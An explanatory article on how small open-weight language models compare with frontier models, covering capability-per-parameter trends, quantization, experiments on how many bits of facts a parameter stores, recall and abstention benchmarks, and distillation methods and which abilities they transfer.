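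*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest scores that open-weight models could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, rather than at a given size, and compared successive periods up to March 2025. These scores hardly changed on four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but kept rising in mathematics. This suggests that small models improved on the four stable tests mainly because developers trained them with more compute per parameter.

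By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Test procedure probably explains part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which grades the four stable tests by the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability, with no written reasoning first. They estimate that a 13-billion-parameter model can reach about 52% on MMLU-Pro. Qwen3 14B scored 77% in Epoch AI's table with reasoning enabled, so Zhang and colleagues' method misses much of what post-training has added.

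Three models with the same 32-billion-parameter base, Qwen2.5, show how large that addition can be. The scores again come from Epoch AI's table.

| Post-training | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning (September 2024) | 47% | 70% | 26 |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 62% | 74% | 41 |
| Reinforcement learning, as QwQ-32B (March 2025) | 59% | 76% | 48 |

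Neither size nor the base model can explain these gains. But the two later versions are reasoning models, which use more tokens per answer and so need more computation. Density doesn't reflect this because it is based only on parameter count. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future versions of the measure should use the amount of arithmetic per answer instead.

Xiao and colleagues also credit much of the rise in density to larger and more carefully cleaned training sets. Developers add synthetic data too, which is text that other models write for training. This text often comes from a stronger model, so nobody has cleanly separated its contribution from that of distillation. Making a small model from a large one doesn't guarantee high density. Xiao and colleagues examined small models made by pruning (removing parts of a larger model) or distillation, and found that only Gemma 2 9B was denser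 than its parent. They suspect that the others had too little training afterwards.

### What quantization adds

Quantization lets a larger model fit into the same memory. The RTX 5090 has room for about 11 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 40 billion at 4 bits. If the model loses no ability, this increase equals six or seven months of growth under the densing law. Developers can't repeat it for long, because 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

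The loss of quality at 4 bits seems modest. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites work in which statistical tests on a model's text failed to detect quantization about half the time. That is weak evidence about difficult tasks, where a few more errors per step could matter. Epoch AI warns that more extreme quantization usually causes a significant loss of quality. Its lag estimates may be slightly too short, because it assumed 4-bit models when working out which models fit in memory but took the scores from existing evaluations instead of testing 4-bit copies.

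Xiao and colleagues combined the growth in density with the growth in computing power per dollar, and calculated that the effective size of the model that a chip of a given price can run doubles every 88 days. Better hardware helps home users less than this rate implies, because memory usually limits what a home computer can run. Ars Technica's *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model* (2026) reports that the AI boom has pushed memory prices up sharply, and that Google designed the 12-billion-parameter version for laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory.

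Falling prices are also a poor measure of density. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but attributes the drop to economic forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms.

### Fast and slow tasks

Li estimated how quickly scores rise among open-weight models of the same total size, using results that developers had published:

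| Benchmark | Points gained per month at fixed size | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science reasoning) | 1.99 | 30 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.82 | 25 |
| MMLU (mostly knowledge) | 0.58 | 30 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.03 | 10 |

The samples are small, and developers choose which scores to publish. Still, it is plausible that capability per parameter grows fastest on tasks that require reasoning and hardly at all on tasks that require factual recall.

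Capability on the first kind of task grew quickly between successive Gemma models. The technology blog skeptiklog (2026) compares Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, with Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026. The score rose from 20.8% to 89.2% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, from 29.1% to 80.0% on the LiveCodeBench programming test, and from 6.6% to 86.4% on a simulated customer-service job. Gemma 3 was not a reasoning model, so adding reasoning probably explains much of the increase.

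The limits that Zhang and colleagues estimated for 13-billion-parameter models show a similar pattern. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, the attainable score rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. In their fit, model size had a larger effect on the odds of a correct answer in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro, but at a score of 94%, even a large increase in the odds adds only a few points. Small models have therefore caught up on this mathematics test partly because it is nearly saturated.

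Whether model size is measured in total or active parameters also matters more for some abilities than for others. Li found that total parameters predicted the factual knowledge of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters did, explaining 67% of the variation compared with 41%. A model with few active parameters can therefore still store a lot of factual knowledge if its total is large.

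## Experiments on how much factual knowledge small models hold

Small models have caught up quickly on reasoning tests but hardly at all on factual questions, because facts and methods use a model's parameters differently. A method for solving equations takes up the same space however often the model uses it, while a list of birthdays takes up more space with every person added. Researchers have measured how much space a fact needs by training models on invented facts.

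### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun, and described these in English sentences with varied wording. Because every value was random, a model could not work one out from another, and the researchers knew exactly how much information the biographies contained.

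They counted that information in bits. One choice among 200 birth cities carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and a whole biography without the name carries 47.6. A model gets credit for the uncertainty it removes. If it has narrowed the birth city down to two equally likely candidates, one bit of uncertainty is left, so it has stored 6.6 bits. The capacity in bits per parameter is

R = N [(log₂ N₀ − ℓ_name) + (log₂ S₀ − ℓ_value)] / P

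where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible biographies and P the number of parameters. The two ℓ terms are the uncertainty, in bits, that the model still has about names and biographies.

When a model had seen each fact 1,000 times in training, in any wording, its capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter. This held for deep and shallow models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, and none exceeded 2.3 bits per parameter. Storing facts about ten million people, at about 51.6 bits each including the name, would therefore take about 258 million parameters. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could answer questions about the other half, so they could also use the facts they had stored.

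Several conditions changed the result:

- **Exposures.** With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.
- **Quantization.** Cutting trained models from 16 to 8 bits per parameter cost almost nothing, but cutting them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7.
- **Mixture of experts.** A model with 32 experts, using 8.8% of its parameters for each token, stored only 1.3 times less per total parameter than a dense model.
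- **Junk data.** When seven-eighths of the training text described other random people, each seen less than once on average, capacity for the useful facts fell as much as 20-fold at 100 exposures. At 1,000 exposures the loss was only 1.3-fold.

The quantization result matters for home users, who usually run models at 4 bits. In 20 gigabytes of memory, a 40-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would store 28 billion bits of facts, while a 20-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would store 40 billion. But Allen-Zhu and Li used only one method, which compresses a model after training, and they suggest that training with low precision in mind may do better.

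When the researchers put a marker, comparable to a website's name, in front of every useful biography, the loss caused by junk data shrank from 20-fold to twofold, because the models learned which source was worth storing. Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm.

### Why another experiment found 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that a model can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of random tokens and measured memorization by how much the trained model helped to compress each string. As they added strings, the total memorized rose and then levelled off, and they took that plateau as the model's capacity. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits did not increase how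 much the model could memorize.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter measures raw storage. Random strings have no grammar to learn, and every token counts towards the total. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentences, and only names and attributes counted. Their figure of 2 bits is therefore a better guide to the facts a model learns from prose, while 3.6 is closer to an upper limit. Morris and colleagues describe the lower figure as an estimate made through quantization, but Allen-Zhu and Li first measured it in unquantized models.

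### From 8 billion parameters to a trillion

Multiplying these rates by the number of parameters, and dividing by eight to turn bits into bytes, gives the following capacities:

| Condition | Bits per parameter | 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 450 GB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 GB | 250 GB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, model cut to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.7 GB | 88 GB |
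| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 1 GB | 125 GB |
| Facts seen 100 times, seven-eighths junk | About 0.05 | 0.05 GB | 6 GB |

At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model could hold the attributes of about 336 million invented people and the larger one those of 42 billion. Both figures are long extrapolations, since Allen-Zhu and Li's largest models had half a billion parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They believe, but did not measure, that those 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.7 bits per word. Li cites a much less optimistic estimate from Lu and colleagues, that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

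For most facts, real training conditions are also much closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. Few facts appear 1,000 times in web text, and facts there are surrounded by details that nobody will ask about. The model also needs some of its parameters for language and reasoning.

### Rules, random facts and rare facts

Many reasoning problems share rules, so better training can fit more reasoning ability into the same parameters. For example, a model that has learned to add doesn't need to store the million sums of two numbers below 1,000. A founding year can't be worked out from a rule like this. Li points out that a model can guess the plausible range, perhaps 500 years, but choosing the right year still takes about 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the year takes four or five parameters, however good the training is. Training on a stronger model's answers doesn't remove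 the need for that space either.

Li tested factual recall in released models with 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15.9 percentage points to accuracy. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.33. It would have risen by 1.29 points a month if factual recall had followed the densing law.

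Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found serious faults in the first version of Li's study, including ambiguous or wrong answers to about 9% of the questions. The trend stayed flat in every check they made, such as comparing models only with others from the same developer. They add that the densing law was never meant to cover factual recall, so Li has found a limit to the law rather than refuted it.

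The lag of small models is hard to express in months because factual recall has stayed flat over time for models of a given size. Li's fitted line gives a score of about 39% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 72% for one with a trillion. GPT-5 scored 75.8% without extended reasoning, which corresponds to about 1.8 trillion parameters on the same line. If recall at a given size stays flat, no laptop-sized model will ever reach GPT-5's score from memory.

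Small models lose rare facts first because training rewards a model each time it predicts a token well. A founding year takes the same 9 bits to store whether it appears in the training text ten times or 10,000 times, but storing the common one helps with 1,000 times as many predictions. Storing a fact also takes repetition, which common facts get. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that one model, tested in Russian, had almost perfect recall of facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

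*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a similar pattern in how well models recall scholarly references. Recall followed an S-shaped curve that depended on model size and on how common the topic was in training data. The curve explained about 60% of the variation among 16 dense models. Larger models mainly improved on rarer topics. Where recall was lowest, models made up references that followed a template.

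Models can lack facts about even famous subjects. For the best-known entities in Li's questions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. A well-known bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them mention when it opened.

### Right, wrong and unanswered

Tests of recall need to separate two things, how many answers a model gets right and what it does with the rest. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, records both. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reproduces some of the original results from 2024:

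| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% |

The cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, each answered less than a quarter as many questions correctly as the larger model from the same company. GPT-4o mini tried to answer almost every question, while Haiku left three-quarters of them unanswered. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, Haiku scores higher than even GPT-4o.

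*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests recall without search tools, using questions from fields such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct.

Right and wrong answers can't add up to more than 100%, so Qwen3.5 27B, which scored −42, got at most 29% of the questions right, and Gemma 4 31B, which scored −45, got at most 27.5%. According to Artificial Analysis, the highest accuracy on the same questions in March 2026 was 56%, from Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro therefore answered at least about twice as many questions correctly as either small model.

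Artificial Analysis released a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is a hallucination rate of about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59%. Carbon recalled less than Fable 5.1 but was much more willing to leave a question unanswered. Public and private questions gave nearly identical scores across 86 models, so training on the public ones probably doesn't explain the ranking.

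Developers can train a model of any size to abstain. On Li's more obscure questions, Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining in 89–97% of the cases where they didn't answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and nano did so in 3–4%, and the older GPT-4.1 in 98–99%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had the same breadth of knowledge, 38.8%, but Llama's rate of false answers was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%. *Jais 3* (2026), the developers' own paper on a family of six models specializing in Arabic, reports that all six mostly abstain when they can't answer correctly, whatever their size. Two of the three frontier models in its comparison almost always guessed.

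A small model can thus get better at indicating which facts it lacks without learning those facts. Too much caution also makes a model less useful. In *KGHaluBench*, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer 56% of the questions.

Even very large open-weight models trail frontier models on obscure facts. On Li's second-hardest level, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 46.4% with reasoning enabled, and GPT-5.5 scored 69.5%.

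### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it supply the rest. To check recall, they asked about the fact in several ways without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

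Larger models mainly stored more facts, which fits the capacity experiments. But frontier models were only a few percentage points less likely to have stored rare facts than popular ones, and often more than 25 points less likely to recall them. Some of the advantage of large models on factual tests may therefore come from better recall rather than greater storage capacity.

The definitions widen that gap somewhat, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model answered four differently worded questions, two of them reversed. Wikipedia facts are also easier than many in Li's set, where reasoning added an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, and nothing at the hardest level. Better recall could help a small model with facts it has half-learned, but not with facts it never stored.

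### Guessing a closed model's size from what it knows

If factual recall depends on a model's size, it should be possible to estimate the size of closed models from their recall. Li's first estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters. After Sturb and LawrenceC corrected the scoring and removed faulty questions, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion. Li conceded that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

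Abstention also distorts these estimates. The same method gives an estimate of about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 but 236 billion for version 4.8, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead uses memorized passages from popular texts and claims only lower bounds on size. These bounds grew strongly between generations for some developers and stayed under a ceiling for others. Neither method is precise enough to determine whether a particular closed model is larger than Kimi K3, but both support the link between size and stored text.

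### What search restores

A small model with a search engine can look up a founding year instead of relying on memory. Li cites work by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts that models failed to recall. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary, also reports that search tools helped on a test where the best models got about a third of facts wrong.

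*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained small models on anonymized text so that they learned language but few facts. On questions without a supporting text, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 3.8%. When these models were given a text to answer from, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than ordinary models' confidence did, with an average mismatch of 9.1 points compared with 12.8. Storing few facts therefore doesn't prevent a model from judging how well a passage supports an answer, and may even help.

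In that experiment, however, the researchers supplied the text. A model working alone needs enough stored knowledge to choose what to search for. For example, someone who asks for help with a slow program may need a particular software library, and a model that hasn't stored the library's name can't search for it directly. It can search for a description of the problem, but this takes extra steps and tokens, and the model may never recognize that a useful library exists.

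Stored knowledge also helps a model notice when a source is wrong. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested models on texts that replaced a true answer with a false one. On topics such as book authors and company founders, some small models could recall almost nothing even without the false text, so they had little to check it against. When offered the true answer and a random alternative, they still favoured the true one at least half the time, though guessing would also be right half the time.

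A model can still look up facts offline in a saved copy of Wikipedia. Allen-Zhu and Li put Wikipedia's text at roughly 22 gigabytes, about the size of a 40-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and a laptop can store both. But an encyclopedia covers mostly the better-known facts. Few computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations have a Wikipedia page, and Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name such a scientist's field and one real piece of their work.

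## Experiments on which abilities distillation transfers

A small model can't store as much knowledge as a frontier model, but it may still learn to solve problems in the same way. Distillation, the most direct way to teach it, trains a student model on the outputs or output probabilities of a teacher model, usually a stronger one. How much the student gains depends partly on the method, but more on which ability developers are trying to transfer.

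### Methods and the access they need

The classic method, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In ordinary training, the student learns only which token came next in the text. The teacher might give that token 90%, a second one 9% and a third 1%, so the student also learns that the second would have been a reasonable choice. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, write the loss for one token as

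L = −τ² Σₐ σₐ(z_T / τ) log σₐ(z_S / τ)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, z_T and z_S are the raw scores from the teacher and the student, and σ turns scores into probabilities. τ is the temperature. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens more weight. At τ = 2, the 90%, 9% and 1% become about 70%, 22% and 7%. The factor τ² keeps the training signal from shrinking as the temperature rises. Minimizing this loss also minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

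A simpler method needs only text. The teacher answers a large set of questions, and the student learns to predict those answers token by token, as in ordinary fine-tuning. This works through any API, but the student gets only one answer to each question, without the near alternatives. Many closed models also hide their full reasoning, and Lambert (natolambert on Substack) argues that answers are very hard to train on without it.

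With either method, the student usually learns from text that it did not write. When it later makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it has had no practice at recovering. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the teacher grade the student's own attempts:

1. The student attempts a task.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token that the student wrote.
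3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

This minimizes what *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and other work call the reverse KL divergence,

D(π‖q) = Σ_y π(y | c) log [π(y | c) / q(y | c)]

where π is the student's probability for token y after the text c, and q is the teacher's. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher 5%, the signal for that token is ln(0.05 / 0.5) ≈ −2.3, a strong push downwards. The reverse divergence heavily penalizes a student for writing things the teacher would almost never write, but only lightly for dropping some of the teacher's alternatives. That suits a small student, which can learn one good approach instead of all of them.

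| Method | What the teacher supplies | Works through an ordinary API |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for all possible tokens | Usually not |
| Training on sampled text | Finished answers, ideally with reasoning | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | A probability for each token the student wrote | Usually not |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it as a teacher with all three methods. A closed model's developer can also use all three, but outsiders can normally use only the second. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* proposes a way around this limit for long tasks, in which the student learns from a teacher whose probabilities it can't see.

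### Savings over reinforcement learning

The main alternative to on-policy distillation is reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own attempts. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of several thousand tokens may earn a single reward for being right or wrong, while in on-policy distillation a teacher model gives feedback on every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as providing a fixed amount of information per attempt, and distillation as providing an amount that grows with the attempt's length.

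The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained its six smaller Qwen3 models, which have between 0.6 and 30 billion parameters. They were trained first on text from larger models and then by on-policy distillation, with Qwen3 models of 32 or 235 billion parameters as teachers. When Alibaba compared the second stage with reinforcement learning, distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920.

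These figures exclude the training of the teacher, which is fair for a developer that already has one. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from an American AI company, reports replicating the Qwen3 result at a fraction of the cost of reinforcement learning. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* puts the compute at about 10% of what reinforcement learning uses, despite its headline. The article's figure of 1,800 GPU hours matches Alibaba's, so it probably isn't a separate measurement.

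Developers can reduce computing time further by training the student on only the opening parts of its answers. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), this cut the training of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 69 GPU hours to 31. Its scores were almost the same in mathematics and slightly lower on GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

### What transfers

The experiments support a rough ranking of abilities:

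| Ability | How well it transfers | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Format and style | Very well | Strong |
| Reasoning with checkable answers | Well, but less reliably below about 3 billion parameters | Strong in mathematics and programming |
| Narrow procedures | Well | Moderate, from a few kinds of task |
| Reliability on long tasks | Partly | Moderate, mostly from very small students |
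| Performance on unfamiliar kinds of task | Unevenly | Moderate |
| Broad factual knowledge | Badly | Strong on storage limits, thin on distillation itself |

Style was the first ability clearly shown to transfer. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) studied open models trained to imitate closed ones such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved the models' style, persona and instruction following, but did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble telling the imitations from the original, so the gap looked smaller than it was. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that companies could protect their lead by pre-training stronger base models.

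That conclusion held up for facts but not for problem solving. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 training samples generated by R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. It also trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5 32B, for more than 10,000 steps with reinforcement learning alone. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
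|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model had the best score on every test. The smallest distilled model scored three times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics, but far lower on science questions and only half as high in programming. If AIME, a mathematics competition, is the headline test, readers can easily mistake this specialized skill for general ability.

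Distillation beat reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's comparison, but the result depends on how good the reinforcement learning is. QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reinforcement-learning version of the same base, beat DeepSeek's distilled model on the Intelligence Index. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the distilled model averaged 91.4% on its reasoning tests, while DAPO, another version trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 93.6%. A third version, trained by reinforcement learning on questions that were probably too easy, averaged 85.1%. Distillation is a dependable, low-cost way to reach a good level, but good reinforcement learning can take the same base model further.

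There is also good evidence that a student learns more than the style of its teacher's reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With enough attempts, models trained with reinforcement learning did no better than their base models, which suggests that the training mainly made existing solutions more frequent. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 stayed clearly ahead of its base model however many attempts both had, and could solve problems that the base model could not.

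Some of what transfers is still style. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a model distilled on a small number of examples used many more logical connectors and human-sounding phrases than one trained by reinforcement learning, and also solved more problems. Style and ability are hard to separate in a reasoning model, because writing "wait" and checking the last step is both a habit of style and a way to catch errors.

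The student models of 2025 probably did better than those of 2023 because they started from stronger base models and trained on a teacher's full reasoning. Many of the training problems also came from mathematics and programming, where developers can find many questions with definite answers.

### Narrow procedures

Some skills are simple enough to pass on through written instructions. In *Artifact Distillation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a bank of instructions for four kinds of task from the LiveBench test, and weaker models consulted it without further training. With the instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 outscored the larger Sonnet 4.5 on spatial puzzles at 60% of the cost, and the open-weight Qwen3.5 27B improved from 73% to 80% overall. The instructions helped when they applied to many questions and supplied a step that the weaker model was missing. All the tasks took a single turn, so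 the results may not extend to longer work.

Several developers also use distillation to combine narrow skills. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says the company trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, then distilled them on-policy into one model. The student matched or exceeded the best specialist in most domains. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA did the same for Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten teachers. These developers used their own models as teachers, so distillation in a training recipe is not by itself evidence of copying from a rival.

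### When distillation beats ordinary training

Developers can also distil during pre-training, where results had been mixed. Google's Gemma models benefited from it, while another group found that it produced weaker models than ordinary training. Busbridge and colleagues explained the difference with a large set of controlled experiments, using teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a law that has this general form:

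L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

Here L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's size, and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. The second term measures how badly the student copies the teacher, and it shrinks with a larger student or more data. The factor g grows as the teacher gets better relative to what the student could have learned alone. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

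According to the law, distillation is more efficient than ordinary pre-training if two conditions hold. The student's compute or data budget must be below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher must already exist or have uses beyond training this student. With enough data, ordinary pre-training always matches distillation.

Running the teacher also takes compute. Training a student takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and getting the teacher's probabilities takes about 2 per teacher parameter. If the teacher is ten times as large as the student, it adds 20 operations for every 6 spent on the student, so each token takes more than four times as much compute. A developer can reduce the compute per student by storing the probabilities and reusing them for several students.

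These conditions favor companies that already run a large model and want a family of smaller ones. The conditions apply to pre-training, and Busbridge and colleagues measured loss on English web text, so their law doesn't predict how much a student model will gain from training on worked mathematics problems.

### Why the strongest teacher may not be the best

The same law explains how improving the teacher can harm the student. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, because its predictions are harder to copy. At first the drop in L_T outweighs the rise in g, but past some point the student would have learned more from a weaker teacher. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap and show that it depends on how well each model can learn, which is only partly a matter of size.

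A similar problem appears when small models are trained on long reasoning. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Li, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned ten student models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long, reflective solutions from a reasoning model with short ones from an ordinary model of the same size, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

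| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short solutions, while larger students did better with long ones. The largest student gained almost 14 points from long solutions. Teacher size mattered less for the small students, and only the two smallest learned better from the small teacher. Llama models showed much the same pattern.

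When one-fifth of the solutions were long and the rest short, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Small models that already specialized in mathematics also had less trouble with long solutions. Both results suggest that small models struggle partly because they lack preparation. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student supports this, since it did well on AIME after training on 800,000 samples, over a hundred times as many as Li and colleagues used.

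The best teacher can also differ from the strongest model when the student is larger. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose training data for reasoning. In one set, they trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 examples from different teachers. QwQ-32B produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, by an average of 1.9 points with programming questions and 2.6 with mathematics questions. Yet R1 itself scored eight points higher than QwQ on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a test based on an Indian entrance exam. A third, smaller teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced much worse students than either, so being weaker does not in itself make a model a better teacher.

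*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with agentic tasks, found a wider mismatch between the strength of a teacher and that of its student. Five teachers carried out 10,000 tasks each, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3 8B on each teacher's records. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on the tests but the worst teacher. Its student solved 21.7% of a sample of SWE-Bench Verified and 3.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the student of GLM-4.7, an older open-weight model, solved 28.0% and 8.6%.

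Hidden reasoning may explain part of this, because OpenAI doesn't show customers its models' full reasoning, while GLM's is visible. Hidden reasoning can't explain the earlier result, since R1 and QwQ both show their reasoning. QwQ belongs to the same Qwen family as the student, so its way of writing may have been easier to learn. Whatever the reason, the findings weaken the assumption that a developer needs the best closed model to distil well.

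A teacher can be a bad match for a student even when both are the same model. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a model the solution to each problem and used it to grade another copy that had to work without it. Across five reasoning models, this reduced accuracy in competition mathematics by up to 17% in relative terms. The two copies were the same size, so a size gap can't explain the drop. A likely cause is that a teacher with the solution gives low marks to the false starts and checks that a student without it needs.

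### Long agentic tasks

Agentic ability transfers in part. Raoof and colleagues used their findings about teachers and tasks to assemble 100,000 records from GLM-4.7, then fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on them. The model's average over seven agentic tests rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. Its score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-Bench Verified and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It also improved on all five tests that the researchers had set aside while designing the data, including one on medical records and one on financial analysis.

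The student is still unreliable on harder tasks, failing almost three-quarters of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where even GPT-5.4 nano did much better. Removing shorter training examples, those with fewer than five turns, improved all three scores the researchers tracked, even when the total amount of text stayed the same.

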